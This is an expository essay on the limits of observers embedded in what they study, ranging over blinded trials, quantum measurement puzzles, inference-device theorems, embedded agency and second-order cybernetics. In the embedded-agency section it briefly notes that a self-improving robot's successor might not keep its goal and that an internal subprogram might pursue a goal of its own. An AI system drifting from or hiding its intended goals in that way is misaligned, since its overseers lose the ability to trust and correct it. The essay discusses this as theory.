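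John Noseworthy and colleagues measured the effect of knowing which treatment a patient received in a Canadian multiple sclerosis trial, reported in 1994. Two neurologists examined each patient, one who knew the treatment and one who didn't. One of the treatments appeared to help when scored by the neurologists who knew, but not when scored by those who didn't. Both groups were specialists examining the same patients, so a lack of skill can't easily explain the difference.

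Blinding removes only the influence of knowing who received which treatment, and it works only while that stays hidden. Patients who develop a dry mouth may guess that they have the real drug. Even perfect blinding has no effect on decisions that people make before or after the trial. A company with a stake in the result may still compare its drug with too small a dose of a rival's, measure blood pressure when patients care about strokes, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

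### The movable cut

Astronomers could treat the observer as a source of error and correct for it, but in quantum physics the observer appears in the rules of the theory.

The theory has two rules for how a system changes. As long as nobody measures the system, its state changes smoothly according to Schrödinger's equation. The state may be a superposition, which means that it combines several possibilities. An electron's spin, for instance, can be in the state

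0.6 (up) + 0.8 (down).

When somebody measures the spin, the other rule applies. She finds "up" with probability 0.6² = 0.36 or "down" with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and from then on the electron is in the state she found. Physicists call this change collapse. But the rules don't define what counts as a measurement, so whoever uses them has to draw a line, or cut, between the system that obeys Schrödinger's equation and the observer who gets a result.

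In a 1932 book, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that the cut between observer and system can move. He used the example of someone measuring a temperature. We can say that she reads the thermometer. We can also count the thermometer as part of the system and say that she sees the light coming from it, or count the light too and say that she registers an image on her retina. However far we go, we eventually have to say that an observer perceives something.

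For the electron, the chain goes like this:

1. A detector interacts with the electron. Schrödinger's equation gives 0.6 (up, detector shows "up") + 0.8 (down, detector shows "down").
2. A camera photographs the detector. The photograph joins the superposition, with one version in each part.
3. Ann looks at the photograph. If we describe her eyes and brain by the same equation, they join it as well.

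The equation never turns the sum into a single term, yet Ann sees only one photograph. Von Neumann proved that we can apply the collapse rule at any link in this chain and still get probabilities of 36% and 64%, so physicists can disagree about where the cut belongs and make the same predictions.

### Wigner's friend

The position of the cut does matter if someone can measure the whole chain from outside. The physicist Eugene Wigner described such a case in 1961.

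1. Wigner's friend, in a sealed laboratory, measures a spin that is in an equal superposition of up and down. She sees one result, say "up", and considers the matter settled.
2. Wigner, outside, applies Schrödinger's equation to the laboratory and everything in it. For him it is in an equal superposition of "up, and she saw up" and "down, and she saw down".
3. In principle he could test the laboratory for exactly that superposition. If his description is right, the test succeeds every time. If the friend's measurement caused a collapse, it succeeds only half the time.

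So their disagreement could be tested in principle, although nobody knows how to isolate and control every atom of a laboratory with a person in it.

Wigner concluded that consciousness ends the chain, but he later abandoned this view, and few physicists hold it today. The puzzle doesn't require a mind, because Wigner's calculation stays the same if we replace the friend with a detector that saves its reading to a disk. In 2019, Massimiliano Proietti and colleagues performed a small version of a related experiment, using photons in place of the friends. In most uses of the term, a quantum observer is any physical system that ends up with a record of what it interacted with.

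### Three assumptions that can't all hold

In 2018, Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner sharpened the puzzle with a thought experiment in which two friends, here called Alice and Bob, are in separate laboratories. Ursula measures Alice's laboratory from outside, and Wigner measures Bob's.

Alice tosses a quantum coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3. After heads, she sends Bob an electron with spin down. After tails, she sends one in an equal superposition, "down plus up". Bob measures whether the spin is up or down. An outside observer who describes the two laboratories without collapse then assigns them an equal superposition of three possibilities: heads and down, tails and down, and tails and up.

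The parts of a superposition can combine with a plus or a minus sign, and a suitable measurement can distinguish "heads plus tails" from "heads minus tails". Ursula makes this measurement on Alice's whole laboratory and announces "OK" if she finds the minus sign. Wigner does the same with "down" and "up" in Bob's laboratory. Suppose Ursula announces OK. She can reason as follows:

1. If Bob had found "down", Alice's laboratory would have been in the state "heads plus tails", and OK would have been impossible. So Bob found "up".
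2. Alice sends only "down" after heads. So if Bob found "up", her coin landed tails.
3. After tails, Alice sends "down plus up", which leaves Bob's laboratory in the plus state. So Wigner can't get OK.

But quantum theory also gives a probability of 1/12 that both get OK. The three possibilities contribute amplitudes of 1/(2√3), −1/(2√3) and 1/(2√3), which add up to 1/(2√3), and squaring this gives 1/12. So in about one round in twelve, Wigner gets OK even though Ursula is certain that he won't.

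Frauchiger and Renner derive the contradiction from three assumptions, at least one of which must be false:

- **Universality:** anyone may apply quantum theory to any system, including one that contains other people who use the theory.
- **Consistency:** if Ursula is certain that Bob, reasoning correctly from the same theory, is certain of something, she may be certain of it too.
- **Single outcomes:** a measurement has one result, so nobody can be right that Wigner both will and won't get OK.

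Many critics object to the way the argument joins its steps. Each step is correct for its own measurements, but nobody could check all of them in one round, because Ursula's measurement of the laboratory disturbs Alice's record of the coin. This is a good reason to distrust Ursula's reasoning, but it amounts to restricting the consistency assumption, which is a substantial concession. Moore's argument for absolute representations assumed that true descriptions of one world can be combined. If consistency fails, what Alice correctly concludes inside her laboratory can't always be combined with what Ursula correctly concludes outside it.

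### Where the interpretations put the observer

Physicists who accept the same equations interpret them differently, and they give up different assumptions.

Hugh Everett's 1957 interpretation keeps Schrödinger's equation and drops collapse. The observer is a physical system with a memory, and she joins the superposition like everything else. Wigner's friend sees "up" in one branch and "down" in another, and neither version notices the other. The interpretation therefore gives up the assumption that a measurement has a single outcome. It comes closest to a view from nowhere, because one state describes the whole universe, including observers. Its main difficulty is explaining what it means for "up" to have a probability of 36% if both results occur.

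In Carlo Rovelli's relational interpretation of 1996, a system has a state only relative to some other system, which can be any object, much as a passenger has a speed only relative to the train or the platform. The result "up" is a fact relative to the friend, but not relative to Wigner until he interacts with her. Rovelli keeps a single outcome for each observer but restricts how observers may combine their conclusions. Critics ask what the friend and Wigner share if even the result of a past measurement can be a fact for her and not for him.

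QBists, among them Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack, also restrict consistency, but for them a quantum state expresses one person's expectations about what she will experience if she acts on the world. The friend and Wigner assign different states because they expect different things, as two people with different information may give different odds on a horse. The observer has to be an agent who can hold expectations, so a disk drive would not qualify, but QBists don't believe that the agent's expectations cause the result. A drawback of QBism is that it explains less about what happens when no agent is involved.

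No experiment so far has decided between the three.

### A universe with nobody outside it

Physicists who apply quantum theory to a closed universe can't stand outside the system they study, as Ursula and Wigner could. A closed universe has finite space and no edge, like the surface of a globe but with an extra dimension. The data don't rule out that our universe is closed (Abdalla, Antonini and colleagues, 2025, *The gravitational path integral from an observer's point of view*).

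Physicists represent a system's possible states by a Hilbert space, whose dimension is the number of states that a measurement could tell apart with certainty. The dimension is 2 for one spin and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for ten spins. For a closed universe, several calculations that combine quantum theory with gravity give 1. Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao (2025) illustrate this with a simplified model in *Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe*. Two states that contain different particles should be perfectly distinguishable, with an overlap of 0, but in the model the square of their overlap averages about 1. In a space with only one state, no experiment could have more than one possible outcome, which doesn't resemble the universe we live in.

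They conclude that a closed universe can have no external observer, and that physicists must include an internal one in the calculation. They assume three things about it:

- It has a limited number of possible states, which limits how precisely it can measure.
- It has some stable states, like the positions of a pointer on a dial, that its surroundings don't disturb.
- Its state is correlated with those surroundings in the quantum sense known as entanglement.

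A person meets these conditions, but they don't include consciousness or belief. Harlow and colleagues then add to their equations a copy of the observer's pointer states, outside the universe, and use it to label the states of the matter inside. The copy is a mathematical device, so the theory doesn't require an actual observer outside the universe. Adding it reduces the squared overlap between different states from about 1 to roughly e^(−S), where S measures the observer's size by how many independent ways it can vary. At S = 10, the overlap is less than 0.00005. For a human being, S is about 10²⁴, and the error is far too small for anyone to detect. A larger observer gets a more precise theory, but only up to a limit, because a large enough observer would make the universe collapse under gravity.

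Abdalla and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. To calculate overlaps, physicists add up contributions from all the spacetimes that could connect an initial state to a final one. In some of these, the observer doesn't exist throughout. Abdalla and colleagues leave those out because they are asking what a particular observer would experience. Surprisingly, allowing fewer spacetimes gives them more states. In their two-dimensional model of gravity, the dimension rises from 1 to d², where d is an enormous number that depends on the strength of gravity.

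Physicists still disagree about what these calculations mean. Antonini, Rath and colleagues argue that the dimension is 1 because a particular way of encoding the universe in a simpler theory fails. *The Observer Paradigm in Semiclassical Gravity* (2026) notes that the many proposed rules for observers lead to much the same mathematics, but that nobody has settled what the observer is. In *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers*, Geng (2026) cites work that questions whether the dimension is 1. He identifies the observer with a field that arises when something in the universe, perhaps an uneven scatter of galaxies, provides landmarks for locating events in space and time.

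None of this shows that human judgement is biased, because a field has no opinions or interests. To find out whether a person judges fairly, someone has to compare her judgements with something else, as Bessel compared his times with Struve's.

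## Can an observer inside a system know all of it?

Anyone who compares two people's judgements is part of the world, and a part can hold only limited information about the whole. Counting states gives a first idea of this limit.

Suppose a world consists of ten switches, each on or off, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Three of the switches make up an observer, and whatever she knows has to be stored in them. She has only 2³ = 8 possible states, so she can sort the world's states into at most eight groups, and she can't tell apart the states within a group. If all the switches vary independently, each of her states is compatible with 128 states of the world. Even if she consisted of nine switches, she would have only 512 states, each compatible with two states of the world.

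She can still choose what to know. If her three switches copy three of the other seven, she knows those three exactly and nothing about the remaining four. Or she could record how many of the seven are on. That number has eight possible values, 0 to 7, so three switches can record it without error. When the count is 3, she can't tell which three are on, and 35 arrangements are possible. But when the count is 0, only one world fits, and she knows the position of every switch, including her own. She can therefore know everything in some worlds, but no way of using her three switches lets her know everything in every world.

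If a world has infinitely many states, counting them doesn't settle whether an observer inside it can know all of it, because an infinite collection can match a part of itself one to one, as the whole numbers match the even numbers.

### Breuer's theorem

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved more generally that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains her. This is true of classical and quantum systems, whether they change by fixed laws or partly by chance.

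The theorem applies whenever two different states of the whole leave the observer in the same state. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), every nontrivial case includes at least one such pair. In classical physics the reason is simply that the observer has fewer ways to vary than the whole system does. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. An observer has only her own state to go on, such as the position of a pointer that is part of her. From it she infers which states the whole system could be in.
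2. Her inference has to agree with the state she is in. If her pointer is at 7, she can't correctly conclude that the whole is in a state where it is at 5.
3. Now take two states of the whole, A and B, which differ somewhere else but both leave her pointer at 7. To know that the whole is in A, she needs a pointer position from which she can infer A and nothing else. By step 2, that position must be 7. To know that the whole is in B, she needs a position from which she can infer only B, and that must also be 7.
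4. She can't infer "only A" and "only B" from the same position, so she can't tell the two states apart.

For example, a letter to Ann is in the post, containing either a job offer or a rejection. If nothing in Ann differs between the two cases, she can't tell which is true. Tomorrow she will read the letter and know what was in the post today. By then other letters will be on their way, which is why the word "present" matters in the theorem.

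In quantum physics, an observer also can't know some of her relations to what she measures. Breuer (1996), in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, concluded that an apparatus can't determine whether it forms a superposition with the object it has measured. Wigner's friend therefore can't check from inside her laboratory whether Wigner's description of the laboratory is right. Brown (2009), in *Relational Quantum Mechanics and the Determinacy Problem*, quotes Rovelli's explanation that an observer's information about something consists in being correlated with it, and "there is no meaning in being correlated with oneself".

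*The Embedded-Observer No-Go Theorem* (Materov, 2026) considers an observer who interacts with the rest of a closed quantum system. It shows that she can't both work out the state of the whole system from her own data and change according to a fixed law of her own, as she would if nothing outside affected her.

### Knowing the rules

None of this stops an observer from knowing the laws that govern her world. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, argues that a deterministic system can contain a complete description of itself, provided that it can carry out any computation. This seems to lead to a regress, since the description would have to include a description of the description. The following instruction shows how to avoid one:

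Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who obeys it writes down all of it, word for word. The instruction contains the same words twice, once as an order and once as the text to copy. Programmers use this method to write programs that print their own code.

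A description of a system's rules can fit inside the system because the rules usually take much less space to write down than the system's full state. In the Game of Life, a mathematical model, each square of an endless grid is on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. People have built working computers out of patterns in this grid. Such a computer could store the rule for the entire grid, but not the current state of every square.

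Knowing a system's rules does not make everything about it predictable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running. Svozil concludes that even a system with a complete theory of itself could not predict all of its own behaviour.

### Laplace's demon

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one moment. If it could also do the calculations, the future would be as plain to it as the past. Writers later called it Laplace's demon. The American physicist and mathematician David Wolpert asked what the demon could do if it were part of the universe it was predicting.

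Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, noticed that observing, predicting and remembering have the same structure. In each, someone sets up an apparatus or a computer to address a question, and ends with an answer. He called anything with this structure an inference device. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, defines an inference device by its setup and its conclusion, which is always "yes" or "no". Both are facts about the history of the universe, because the device is in the universe.

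A device infers a quantity, such as the state of the sky at noon, if it passes a test for each value the quantity can have. There must be some setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?", which means a correct answer in every possible history that contains that setup. The smallest example Wolpert gives has only three possible histories. Here it is with the sky as the quantity:

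| History | Setup | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | yes | cloudy |
| B | 2 | no | cloudy |
| C | 1 | no | clear |

In setup 1, which occurs in histories A and C, the device answers "Will it be cloudy?" correctly in both. In setup 2, which occurs only in history B, it correctly answers "no" to "Will it be clear?" The device therefore infers the state of the sky, even though setup 2 might only print "no". Under Wolpert's definition, an answer counts even if it is right by accident. This makes his negative results stronger, because a device that fails such an easy test would also fail a harder one.

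His first theorem is that for every device there is some quantity it can't infer. He proves it by asking the device about its own answer. Suppose an engineer connects a lamp to a prediction machine so that the lamp will be off at noon if the machine prints "yes" at eleven o'clock, and on if it prints "no". If someone asks the machine whether the lamp will be on at noon, either answer will be wrong.

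A faster computer, better data or different laws of physics wouldn't help, and neither would more demons. Suppose Laplace built a second demon for the questions that defeat the first, then a third, and finally an "overseer demon" that picks the right one for each question. Together they would still be one device with one final answer, and an engineer could connect the lamp to that answer.

Wolpert proved that for each device there are facts it can't learn or predict, though another device may be able to. A bystander who knows how the machine works can tell what it will print, and therefore whether the lamp will be on. Scientific American reported that, whatever the laws of a universe, there are facts about it that its inhabitants can't learn or predict, which might wrongly suggest that certain facts are hidden from everybody. It also reported that the physicist Philippe Binder thinks physicists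 can hope only for a "theory of almost everything". That remark is misleading if a "theory of everything" means a complete set of laws, because physicists could know every law of nature and still face questions like the one about the lamp.

The theorem doesn't refute determinism either. Takács argues that a perfect predictor can't exist and that determinism therefore contradicts itself. But the machine and the lamp can both be deterministic. The contradiction comes from assuming that a machine inside the system is always right, even about a lamp that reverses its answer. Laplace didn't say that his demon was part of the universe, and a demon that watched from outside without affecting anything could predict the lamp.

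### Two devices that predict each other

Wolpert's second theorem shows that two devices can't both infer the other's conclusion if they are "distinguishable". Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice is answering "yes", while Alice has to say whether Bob is answering "no". If Bob says "yes", he is right only if Alice also says "yes", but then Alice is wrong, because Bob isn't answering "no". If Bob says "no", he is right only if Alice also says "no", and she is wrong again. One of them may infer the other perfectly, but they can't both. In a group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest.

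The condition matters because two devices can infer each other if the awkward pairs of questions can't come up together. The theorem also requires guaranteed answers. If the awkward pairs are possible but rare, both devices can come as close to perfect as anyone likes. Wolpert shows this with a table of sixteen possible cases, in which he can choose a small probability for the awkward pairs. If they come up 4% of the time, each device answers the more common question correctly 98% of the time and the other question every time, which averages about 99% over the two questions.

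The limit is much stricter if the two setups are statistically independent. Wolpert uses a scale on which 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance. If each device is equally likely to get either question, whatever question the other gets, the product of their scores can't exceed 1/4. For example, each could score 1/2 by always answering one question correctly and guessing at the other, which makes it right 75% of the time. So how well two observers can predict each other depends largely on how their questions are related, and two people who know which questions to expect may do very well.

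### Being told what you will choose

People also respond to predictions about themselves. In 1960, the British physicist and neuroscientist Donald MacKay based an argument about free choice on this fact. Suppose a scientist knows the exact state of Ann's brain and predicts that she is about to order tea. If he keeps quiet, he may be right every time. MacKay asked what happens if the scientist tells her the prediction.

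1. The scientist worked from the state of Ann's brain before she heard the prediction. If she believes him, her brain changes, and his information is out of date.
2. He can allow for this by looking for a prediction that will come true if she believes it. Suppose "tea" is such a prediction.
3. He has now assumed that she will believe him. If she doesn't, her brain will be in yet another state, from which she may order coffee.
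4. So he has nothing to tell her that she would be right to accept and wrong to reject regardless of how she responds. A prediction of next year's eclipses is different, because the Moon will be in the same place whether or not she believes it.

MacKay concluded that Ann's choice remains open to her in a real sense, even if her brain works entirely by fixed laws. He was right that a silent onlooker can know something about Ann that she can't simply take over from him. This limits what she can know about herself, but the onlooker's prediction is still objective, since anyone who keeps quiet can check it. It doesn't follow that she could have ordered something else. If fixed laws govern her brain, they also govern how she reacts to the scientist, and a second onlooker who knew about their conversation could predict what she orders after it.

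MacKay also thought a prediction couldn't allow for the effect of telling it to the person it is about, because each correction would need another. Wolpert replies that this is "just not true", since engineers routinely build controllers that allow for the effects of their own actions. A forecaster can sometimes do the same by finding a forecast that is still correct after she publishes it.

### Agents inside their world

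Most theories of rational action avoid these problems by placing the agent outside its environment. The agent and the environment affect each other only through the agent's observations and actions. Someone playing a video game is in roughly this position. She may lose, but nothing in the game can alter her brain. The best-known mathematical version is AIXI, an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself, so none of those environments could contain it.

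In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described four groups of problems that arise when an agent is part of its environment. A robot that tidies a house and runs on a computer under the stairs can illustrate them.

- The robot has to compare the results of different actions. If it can work out from its own program what it will do, it is unclear what it should suppose would happen if it did something else.
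- Its model of the house has to fit inside the house. It can't store every detail, including the details of the computer that holds the model, so the true state of the house may not be among the possibilities it considers.
- It can rewrite its program or build a better robot. It then needs some way to make sure that a successor cleverer than itself will still want to tidy the house.
- It consists of parts, and these can work against each other. If one part finds good plans by creating smaller programs to search for them, one of those programs may pursue a goal of its own.

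The first problem can lead an agent to choose badly for reasons that are formally correct. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that chooses between $5 and $10 by proving statements about its own program. Suppose it proves that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing, and so it takes the $5. The statement it proved is true, because in formal logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, and the agent never takes the $10. People don't reason like this, but it is hard to say which rule the agent should have followed instead.

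The second problem is the counting argument again. The good regulator theorem in cybernetics makes it look more serious because it links successful control to having a model of the thing controlled, though the robot needs to model only what affects its task. In *The World Is Bigger* (2025), Alex Lewandowski and colleagues represented an agent as a program running inside a universal computer. They proved that such an agent, however large, is in the same position as one that sees only part of a world with infinitely many states. Because the agent will never have a final model, they judge it by how well it keeps learning.

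Others have tried to make AIXI part of its world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth and Hutter precisely defined the failures commonly attributed to AIXI and proved that they occur. They focused on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so self-prediction alone doesn't prevent every failure.

Self-prediction helps when the world contains similar agents. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Alexander Meulemans and colleagues designed agents that are uncertain about their own future actions and learn about themselves as they learn about everything else. A game with invented payoffs shows why self-prediction helps. Two agents each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, they get 3 points each, and if neither does, they get 1 each. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other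 gets 5. An agent that treats the other's choice as unrelated to its own will refuse, because refusing earns more whatever the other does.

Suppose an agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability p, perhaps because they run the same program. It expects 3p points if it cooperates and 5 − 4p if it refuses, so cooperating is better if p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Some decision theorists object that the agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, and that refusing would still earn more. Meulemans and colleagues showed that agents that predict themselves can cooperate in ways classical agents can't, and that idealized ones can form consistent predictions of each other. This doesn't conflict with Wolpert's second theorem, because their agents make probabilistic predictions without guarantees.

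### What a second observer can see

An observer inside a system can't know it both completely and infallibly, but people rarely need either. Someone testing whether a program deletes files wants a reliable answer, which she can get without a complete description of the program or of herself.

The observer can also ask somebody else. In the ten-switch example, any two worlds that look the same to the first observer differ in at least one of the other seven switches, and a second observer who reads that switch can tell them apart. But the second observer has blind spots too, and pooling their knowledge doesn't remove them all. If she also consists of three switches, the two observers have 64 states between them, too few to distinguish all 1,024 worlds.

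A second observer can even check whether the first is observing correctly, which the first can't fully do for herself. Aerts (2018) proves this in *Undecidable classical properties of observers* with an argument much like the one about the lamp. Suppose an observer can always tell whether she has a certain property. Her perfect observation of this property is then another fact about her, which she can't observe perfectly. If she could, she would also need to recognize a state in which she failed. In that state she would correctly report that she wasn't observing perfectly, but this would itself be a perfect observation, so her report would be wrong.

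Aerts points out that relying on a second observer leads to a regress, because the second observer can't fully check herself either. Like the experimenter's regress, this rules out a guarantee but still allows a useful check. Aerts allows that observers may still be right with high probability.

The second observer can predict whether the lamp will be on at noon because the lamp responds to the machine and not to her. If the engineer rewires the lamp to do the opposite of what she predicts, she will be wrong every time, and the machine may be able to predict what the lamp will do.

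## What did cybernetics change by counting the observer in?

The lamp responds to the machine without affecting it. When two things affect each other, they form a feedback loop. Cybernetics is the study of such loops in machines, animals and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948, and at first its researchers mostly described loops as if they were outside them.

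### A heater and its engineer

Take a room with an electric heater. A thermometer measures the temperature, and a controller compares it with a target of 20°C. The colder the room, the more heat the heater gives out, and the warmer air changes the thermometer's reading. Suppose that for every degree below the target, the heater keeps the room four degrees warmer than the air outside. If it is 0°C outside, the room settles at the temperature T for which

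T = 0 + 4 × (20 − T)

This gives 16°C. If it is 10°C outside, the same calculation gives 18°C, so the loop reduces a ten-degree change in the weather to a two-degree change in the room.

In first-order cybernetics, an engineer who draws this loop includes the thermometer, the controller, the heater and the room. She leaves herself out, although she chose the 20°C target and decided that the system includes the room but not the street.

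The room never reaches 20°C, because the heater gives out heat only when there is an error to correct. A controller that also adds up past errors can close the gap in steady weather, but when the weather changes, the room has to cool a little before the controller can react. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the British psychiatrist and cybernetician Ross Ashby as saying that such a regulator is "fundamentally incapable of being 100 percent efficient", because holding the error at zero would cut it off from the information it needs. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow, which does better than the heater because it produces more heat when cold air blows on its skin, before its blood has cooled.

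### Enough responses

A regulator also needs enough different responses. Ashby defined a thing's variety as the number of states it can be in, and his law of requisite variety sets the minimum variety a regulator must have.

A dial with six positions is set to 0. A child turns it by up to five clicks, and her father sees how far she turned it and tries to turn it back. If he can turn it by any number of clicks, he can always return it to 0. If he can only leave it alone or turn it back three clicks, his best policy is to leave it alone at 0, 1 or 2 and turn it back at 3, 4 or 5. The dial then ends up at 0, 1 or 2, and no policy with two responses can limit it to fewer than three positions.

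In general, a regulator with R responses to D possible disturbances can't reduce the number of outcomes below D ÷ R, which here is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. This limit applies only if different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response stays the same. Often they don't, as when one roof keeps out drizzle, hail and snow. Someone who controls a complicated system needs enough responses for the differences that matter to her purpose, and these differences may be far fewer than the system's states.

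### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby's title suggests that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. In their proof, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that in a certain state the regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes.
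2. It could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall. So it wasn't optimal.
3. In an optimal regulator, then, all the responses to a given state lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without doing any worse.
4. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one fixed response to each state.

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because anyone who knows the system's state can tell how the regulator will respond. In this sense, a device that heats a room when it is cold, cools it when it is hot and otherwise does nothing is a model of the room.

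The title claims much more than this. Conant and Ashby themselves note that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are unnecessarily complex. The blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, which calls theirs perhaps "the most misleading title and summary" on any mathematics paper, adds two objections. The proof assumes that the regulator already knows the system's state perfectly. Also, a device that merely copied that state would count as a model, as would one that always gave the same response, if that response always worked.

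The post also describes a case in which a regulator does need a model. Suppose a doctor reads a patient's file in the morning and has to make a decision about him in the afternoon, but doesn't yet know which decision. She wants to remember as little as possible and still decide as well as the file allows. If the possible decisions are varied enough, her memory has to preserve exactly how probable the file makes each condition he might be in. But people still repeat the theorem as its title states it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) does so, and says that a thermostat has a model of room temperature.

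### Who is inside the box?

Wiener had warned in 1948 that people who study societies are closely tied to what they study. An astronomer is too small to affect the stars, but a missionary who writes down a language for the first time may turn his own misunderstandings into its rules. For this and other reasons, Wiener doubted that cybernetics would do as much for social science as the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson hoped.

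In the late 1960s Mead urged the American Society for Cybernetics to apply its principles to itself. The physicist Heinz von Foerster edited the transcript of her speech and, as he recalls in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991), titled it "Cybernetics of Cybernetics". In 1974 he distinguished first-order cybernetics, the cybernetics of observed systems, from second-order cybernetics, the cybernetics of observing systems. In second-order cybernetics, an engineer's diagram of a heating system includes the engineer herself. She raises the target temperature to 22°C when she feels cold, then lowers it again when she sees the electricity bill.

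In *For God's Sake, Margaret* (Bateson and Mead, 1976), a conversation with the magazine editor Stewart Brand, Bateson drew a box with an input and an output, which is what he thought computer scientists study. Around it he drew a larger circuit that included the surroundings and the person studying them. Brand remarked that the engineer is outside the box and Wiener is inside it, and Bateson and Mead each replied that they were inside it too. Mead's example of such a circuit was a mother and her baby. Researchers had explained a mother's behaviour by her baby's temperament, but cybernetics helped them describe how the mother responds to what the baby has learned.

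Bateson also said that the lines around the box are only conceptual. If so, an engineer who leaves herself out has made a choice, which may be a good one. A diagram without her will predict the room's temperature well if she sets the heater to 20°C and goes away for the weekend, but not if she stays and keeps adjusting the dial. Being "inside the box" means that she isn't causally separate from the system, and how much this matters depends on how strongly she affects what she wants to predict.

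### Von Foerster's argument against objectivity

Von Foerster (1979) drew a more radical conclusion in *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*. He defines objectivity as the demand that "The properties of the observer shall not enter the description of his observations." He argues that nobody can meet this demand, because describing anything requires the abilities to observe and describe, which are properties of the observer. He concludes that the demand is nonsense, and that calling everything subjective is nonsense too, because the negation of nonsense is still nonsense. Instead, he wants to ask what the properties of an observer are.

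He gives the example of obscenity. If Mr X calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about Mr X and very little about the painting.

The argument depends on what it means for a property to "enter" a description. Von Foerster shows that every description needs a describer, which hardly anyone denies. But a description can still be free of standpoint, like a chemist's statement that a lead atom has 82 protons. "Obscene" suits his argument because people use the word partly to express their own reactions, which they don't do with "82 protons". If he means that objectivity is nonsense for everyone, he also faces the objection that this claim would itself hold regardless of the observer.

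His question about the observer's properties is still a good one. The astronomers who corrected for the personal equation had to describe the observer before they could remove her influence from the result.

In the 1991 lecture he makes the related demand that a complete theory of the brain account for the fact that someone used a brain to write it. Williams, who defended objectivity, similarly said that the absolute conception must explain how anyone could arrive at it.

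### Responsibility

For von Foerster, the main consequence was ethical. He distinguishes questions that a rule settles from questions people have to decide for themselves. The rules of arithmetic settle whether 3,396,714 is divisible by two, so nobody can choose the answer. But he thinks people have to choose whether they are apart from the universe, watching it as if through a peephole, or part of it, so that whatever they do changes both it and themselves. They are responsible for that choice. He says objectivity is a popular way to avoid this responsibility, because it reduces the observer to a copying machine. Hierarchies serve the same purpose when everyone in them can say they were only following orders.

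He is right that people use objectivity as an excuse. An official may say that "the score" rejected an applicant, although someone chose what it measures and where the threshold is. But the official can be responsible for those choices even if the score is objective. An applicant who wants to hold him to account needs to establish facts that don't depend on the official's point of view, such as what he knew and when.

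Also, the question about the universe probably does have an answer, because whether an observer physically affects what she observes is a matter of fact. A thermometer placed in hot water, for example, cools the water slightly. The observer can still choose how much of her own part to take into account and whether to accept responsibility for it.

Von Foerster also says that someone who sees herself as part of the universe can give moral instructions only to herself. Yet he recommends that everybody act to increase the number of choices, which is an instruction to other people.

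### Machines that change when someone tests them

Von Foerster (2003) also made an argument about outside testers in *Understanding Understanding*. He calls a machine trivial if the same input always produces the same output. His example replaces each letter of a four-letter alphabet, turning A into B, B into C, C into D and D into A. There are 24 codes of this kind, and a tester can identify the right one by trying each letter once. A non-trivial machine also has an internal state that can change with each use, so it may turn A into B now and into D a minute later.

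| Machine with four input and four output letters | Possible machines |
|---|---|
| Trivial, every letter has a different output | 24 |
| Trivial, letters may share an output | 4⁴ = 256 |
| Non-trivial, 24 internal states | 4⁹⁶, or about 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ |
| Non-trivial, 256 internal states | 4¹⁰²⁴, or about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶ |

Von Foerster gives the last number as roughly 10⁶²⁰, which is about three thousand times too large, but the error doesn't affect his argument. A tester who had checked one candidate every microsecond since the universe began would have checked fewer than 10²⁴. Von Foerster concludes that no one can analyse even a fairly simple non-trivial machine from outside.

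Ross Ashby built a real one at the University of Illinois and asked graduate students to work out how it worked. Von Foerster, working late, found them filling in tables and told them to give up. They were still there at six in the morning, and Ashby later told them there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities. Von Foerster remembered a machine with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states, for which his own formula gives only about 4.3 billion. In *Anecdotes* (2013), Stuart Umpleby instead recalls an aluminium box with two switches and two lights, in which pressing one of the switches changed the internal configuration. Ashby himself spent many hours at his kitchen table trying to work it out.

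The task is easier than the huge numbers make it look, because a tester doesn't have to check candidates one at a time. If she could put the machine into each of its 24 states and try all four letters in each, she would have every output after 96 trials. The difficulty is that she can't see or reset the machine's state, and may not know how many states there are. However long she tests, a machine with more states could have given the same answers so far and still give a different one next time.

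This limit on completeness doesn't depend on the observer being part of the system. A tester who is outside the box in every ordinary sense still can't identify its wiring, though the person who built the box knows it.

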